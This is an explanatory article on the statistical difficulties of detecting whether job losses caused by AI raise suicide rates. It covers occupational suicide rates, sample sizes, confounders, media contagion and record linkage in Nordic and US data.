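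Using the usual occupation can also make a shrinking occupation look dangerous. Researchers calculate a suicide rate by dividing the deaths recorded on certificates by the number of workers in a census survey. In *Suicide Rates by Industry and Occupation*, CDC researchers Sussell, Peterson and colleagues included only people currently working in each occupation in the number of workers. Suppose 15 of 100,000 bookkeepers die by suicide each year, and 20,000 bookkeepers then move to other work. If the death certificates of those who left still list them as bookkeepers, the figures will show 15 deaths among 80,000 people, or about 19 per 100,000, a 25% increase although nobody's risk has changed.

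In *Hawaiʻi Suicide Rates by Occupation 2013–2023*, Le and Galanis (2026) found an exceptionally high age-adjusted suicide rate among military personnel. They suspect that the deaths include people who had left the military, while the count of workers does not. Death certificates do not help to separate former from current personnel, because the people who fill them in are instructed not to write "retired".

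Sampson, Bonauto and Marcum (2026), in *Suicide and Drug Overdose Mortality Among Washington State Workers*, reduced the problem by counting people under their most recent job if they had worked in the past five years. An unemployed bookkeeper would then still be counted as a bookkeeper, but one who now drives a van would be counted as a driver. They cite research showing that people's usual and current occupations mostly match, but the two may match less often in an occupation that many people have had to leave.

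### Suicide rates by occupation

Suicide is more common in construction and farming than in most office work. The table shows yearly deaths per 100,000 workers from the CDC and Washington State studies. The Washington figures also include deaths of undetermined intent, which made up about 6% of the total.

| Occupation group | US men, 2021 | US women, 2021 | Washington State, both sexes, 2014–2023 |
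|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 65.6 | 25.3 | 54.9 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 49.9 | not calculated | 23.6 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 44.5 | 14.1 | 29.0 |
| Office and administrative support | 23.2 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Computer and mathematical | 16.1 | 4.9 | 14.0 |
| Business and financial operations | 13.5 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| All occupations | 32.0 | 8.0 | 19.3 |

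If job loss doubled everyone's risk of suicide, it would add about 66 deaths a year per 100,000 men in construction, 16 per 100,000 men in computer work and 7 per 100,000 women in office support. Job losses in the office work most exposed to AI would therefore cause far fewer additional deaths than the same number of losses in factories or on building sites.

This reasoning assumes that job loss multiplies the risk by the same factor in every occupation. It could instead add about as many deaths per job lost among office workers as among builders, even though office workers start from a lower rate. The Danish closure study tentatively supports this possibility, since the relative risk was very high among steady workers, who had a low suicide rate.

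Some occupations that AI threatens already have high suicide rates. The CDC figures are 53 per 100,000 for male writers and authors and 93 for male artists. These are probably overestimates, because many people whose families describe them as artists earn their living in another job, and the survey of workers counts them under that job.

Occupational differences also partly reflect who does each job. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM) reports that men without a bachelor's degree died by suicide about twice as often in 2023 as men with one (36 against 17 per 100,000). Sampson and colleagues found that construction workers had higher suicide rates than other men in every racial and ethnic group, so the workforce's racial and ethnic make-up does not explain the difference, but they did not adjust for education.

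### Occupations with too few deaths

Statistical offices withhold small numbers to protect privacy and because rates based on them are unreliable. In Washington State, Sampson and colleagues withheld every count below ten and every rate with a relative standard error above 25%. The relative standard error of a count of deaths is about 1 divided by the square root of the count, so a rate needs at least about 16 deaths to meet that limit. Sussell and colleagues required 20. Le and Galanis combined occupations until each group had at least 30 deaths, which left 25 categories for 1,988 deaths over 11 years.

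Few occupations have enough suicides in a single year to meet these limits. At a rate of 15 per 100,000 a year, an occupation with 75,000 members across the United States would have about 11 suicides a year, and its members in Washington State would account for about one every four years.

Researchers can combine years or occupations to reach the minimum, but either step can hide the effect of AI. The Washington figures cover 2014 to 2023, and ChatGPT became available only about a year before that period ended. Combining occupations puts junior programmers in the same group as senior ones, mathematicians and IT managers. If 5% of computer workers lost their jobs and their risk doubled, the rate for the whole group would rise from 14.0 to 14.7. That is well within the published interval of 12.4 to 15.7, which is based on ten years of data.

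Young workers have been the most affected by AI so far, but an occupation can have too few suicides to compare by age. Le and Galanis wanted to compare age groups in the five occupations with the highest suicide rates in Hawaiʻi. They could not do so for musicians and artists because only 21 men in that group had died by suicide.

### How many deaths would show an effect

Suppose 100,000 people lose their work to AI and their usual suicide rate is 15 per 100,000 a year, close to the rate Hill and colleagues found among Americans aged 25 to 54. If losing the work doubles the risk, 30 of them will die by suicide in the next year instead of 15.

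The 15 additional deaths would be undetectable in the national total of roughly 49,000. If deaths occur independently, their number varies by chance with a standard deviation equal to its square root, here about 220. For the additional deaths to reach twice that, or 440, almost 3 million people would have to lose their work and their suicide risk would have to double.

The real total also changes from year to year for reasons that are hard to identify. It fell by 422 between 2023 and 2024, and experts in an Associated Press report said it was hard to know exactly why the rate had fallen (Newsday, 2025). If a change of more than 400 deaths is this hard to explain, nobody could attribute 15 deaths to AI.

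The effect would be much easier to see if researchers could link each death to the person's work history. Among the 100,000 displaced people, they would expect 15 deaths and find 30. The standard deviation of the expected count is 3.9, so 30 is almost four standard deviations above it. Chance would produce 30 or more deaths in about one in 2,400 studies.

Smaller effects need many more people. If *E* is the number of deaths expected without any effect and *r* is the relative risk, a study needs

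(*r* − 1) × √*E* = 1.96 + 0.84 × √*r*

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, in standard deviations. The 0.84 adds a margin so that four out of five studies would detect a real effect. For a 20% rise in risk, *r* is 1.2 and the right-hand side is 2.88. Dividing by 0.2 gives 14.4, and squaring that gives 207 expected deaths. At 15 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a study would need about 1.4 million person-years to expect 207 deaths.

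| Relative risk | Person-years needed at 11.6 per 100,000 (office support in Washington) | At 15 per 100,000 | At 54.9 per 100,000 (construction in Washington) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 85,000 | 66,000 | 18,000 |
| 1.5 | 310,000 | 240,000 | 65,000 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 million | 1.4 million | 380,000 |
| 1.1 | 7.0 million | 5.4 million | 1.5 million |

These are minimum figures, because they assume that researchers know the normal suicide rate exactly. They also show why the effect would be harder to detect among office workers than among construction workers.

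American employers have attributed about 214,000 job cuts to AI since 2023. Even if every cut were a real displacement and researchers could identify each person, one year of follow-up could detect a doubling of risk but not a 20% rise. Following the same people for six and a half years would provide 1.4 million person-years. But the increase in suicide among displaced Danish men was largest in the first year and then faded, so including the later years would mostly dilute the measured effect.

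A larger sample would not remove selection bias. With 10 million person-years, researchers could measure a relative risk of 1.2 very precisely and still not know whether job loss had caused the increase.

### Nobody left to compare

Research on plant closures could compare displaced workers with others because most plants stayed open, but AI is reaching offices everywhere at about the same time. Suppose AI raises the suicide rate by 3 per 100,000 in the most exposed occupations and by 2 in the others, where people fear for their jobs or compete with displaced workers for new ones. A difference-in-differences study would estimate an effect of only 1 per 100,000, and would find no effect if AI raised the rate equally in both groups.

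National figures also combine any effect of job loss with any effect of talking to chatbots.

A comparison of suicide rates before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would also reflect other changes. The United States had introduced the 988 crisis line four months earlier, interest rates were rising, and the suicide rate had recently rebounded from a two-year fall around the start of the pandemic. Researchers could instead compare firms that adopted AI at different dates, if enough firms disclosed when they did so.

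A steady national suicide rate would not rule out harm from AI. Garnett and Zehner (2025), in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*, found that the age-adjusted rate was 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2018 and 14.1 in 2023. From 2022 to 2023, the rate fell among men aged 75 and older but rose among women of the same age. The national average could similarly hide a rise among young office workers.

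### How publicity changes the figures and the risk

News reports of suicides can multiply without any rise in deaths, as happened with the Indian reports. Coverage may also affect official records, because relatives may be more likely to tell investigators about a lost job once the press has linked AI to suicide.

Coverage can also raise the risk itself, an effect researchers call contagion. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the month or two after the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide. The evidence on ordinary news reports was less clear. A 13% rise is more than half the 20% effect in the calculation above. If heavy coverage of AI and suicide affected displaced workers most, a study would attribute some deaths to job loss when the coverage had contributed to them.

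The WHO publishes guidance for journalists because of this risk. It advises them not to give stories about suicide undue prominence, describe how or where a person died, present suicide as a solution to problems, or reduce a suicide to a single cause. It recommends telling readers where to find help and reporting on people who coped with a crisis. Austrian research has linked stories about coping to a later fall in suicides.

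A headline that blames AI for someone's death goes against this guidance. Researchers can follow the guidance by publishing rates for whole groups, along with group sizes, instead of lists of cases.

### Linking work and death records in the Nordic countries

The most informative study would probably come from a Nordic country, because the registers used in the closure studies also cover income, education and prescriptions. Researchers could follow people who left jobs that AI had taken over, and graduates in fields exposed to AI who never found a first job. Income records would also show when a person's skills lost value while they kept working, which layoff data don't show.

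The registers do not record whether AI was the reason for a job loss, so researchers would also need to know which workplaces use it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard showed this is possible by linking surveys on chatbot use to Danish work records, but they studied earnings and working hours, not health.

The main limitation is the number of people studied. The Danish closure study included 33,070 men, or about 132,000 person-years over the first four years. By the formula above, a study of that size could reliably detect only a rise of about 70% or more, and it estimated a rise of 86%. Collecting that many men took 17 years of closures. If AI raised the risk by 20%, it would take a long time to detect the rise with Danish data alone. Combining data from several Nordic countries would help, but all of them have generous benefits, so the result might understate the risk in the United States.

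### Matching layoffs to deaths in the United States

American researchers used to have a better record of layoffs, the Mass Layoff Statistics program of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Its staff interviewed employers about the cause of each mass layoff, as the radio station WFAE reported in 2013. BLS's *Mass Layoffs Summary* (2013) announced the end of the program, which the bureau cut to save money during that year's federal budget cuts. The last monthly figures came out in June 2013, more than nine years before ChatGPT, but if the program had continued, its staff could have asked employers about AI.

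Researchers can still match the layoff notices that large employers must file to deaths in the same county, much as Hill and colleagues did with the older data. A single layoff would be too small to reveal an effect. If 500 people in a county of 100,000 lost their jobs and their suicide risk doubled, the county would have less than one additional suicide a year. A study would need hundreds of layoffs, and it would still not show whether the people who died had lost their jobs.

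Layoff notices also leave out small employers, freelancers and graduates who were never hired. Remote work adds a new difficulty, because an office in Seattle may dismiss people who live in thirty different counties. Suicides among those living elsewhere would not be counted in the county of the layoff.

Linking individual work records to death records would avoid most of these problems. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter did this in their study of displaced Pennsylvania workers, using state wage records and federal death records. Those death records did not give the cause of death, but the CDC's National Death Index does. The obstacles are mainly legal and administrative, since each state holds its own wage records and has its own rules for sharing them.

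Researchers could interview relatives to learn when and why a job ended. Snowdon recommends such interviews, called psychological autopsies, for deaths whose intent is unclear. A case-control study would need the same interviews about living people. It would miss whatever relatives did not know, and after heavy news coverage some relatives might blame AI more than the person who died did.

### Earlier signals

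Distress usually appears in other records before researchers can count deaths. These records are quicker to obtain and cover more people, but each can change for reasons unrelated to distress.

The 988 line received more than 19 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and October 2025, according to KFF. Over that period, its counselors answered a larger share of contacts and answered faster. More contacts may therefore mean that more people know about the line and get through. The totals also do not show whether the people making contact had lost a job.

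Hospital visits for suspected suicide attempts are a closer measure of suicide. *Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025* (Gotkine, 2026) reports that these made up a smaller share of emergency department visits in 2025 than in 2021, with the largest falls among adolescents and females. But the share also falls if more people come in for other reasons, as they probably did after the pandemic. Women make most suicide attempts but most deaths are among men, so hospital visits could remain steady while deaths rose among men who had lost work to AI.

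The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts* reports that 454,000 more Americans said they had attempted suicide in 2024 than in 2021. These survey figures rose in roughly the same years that the hospital share fell and the death rate hardly changed. Someone could therefore choose a series to argue either that AI was harming people or that it was not.

Prescriptions are the most promising early signal where researchers can link them to work histories. In Austria, Andreas Kuhn, Rafael Lalive and Josef Zweimüller found that job loss increased spending on antidepressants and hospital treatment for mental health problems. A Nordic study of people displaced by AI could look for the same pattern within a year or two, long before there were enough suicides to analyze.

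American prescription data could be misleading because many people lose their health insurance along with their job, so prescriptions might fall just as the need for treatment rose. Even in a country with public health care, prescription data leave out people who never see a doctor. They also include people who are getting help, and treatment may be one reason why a rise in depression does not lead to a rise in suicide.
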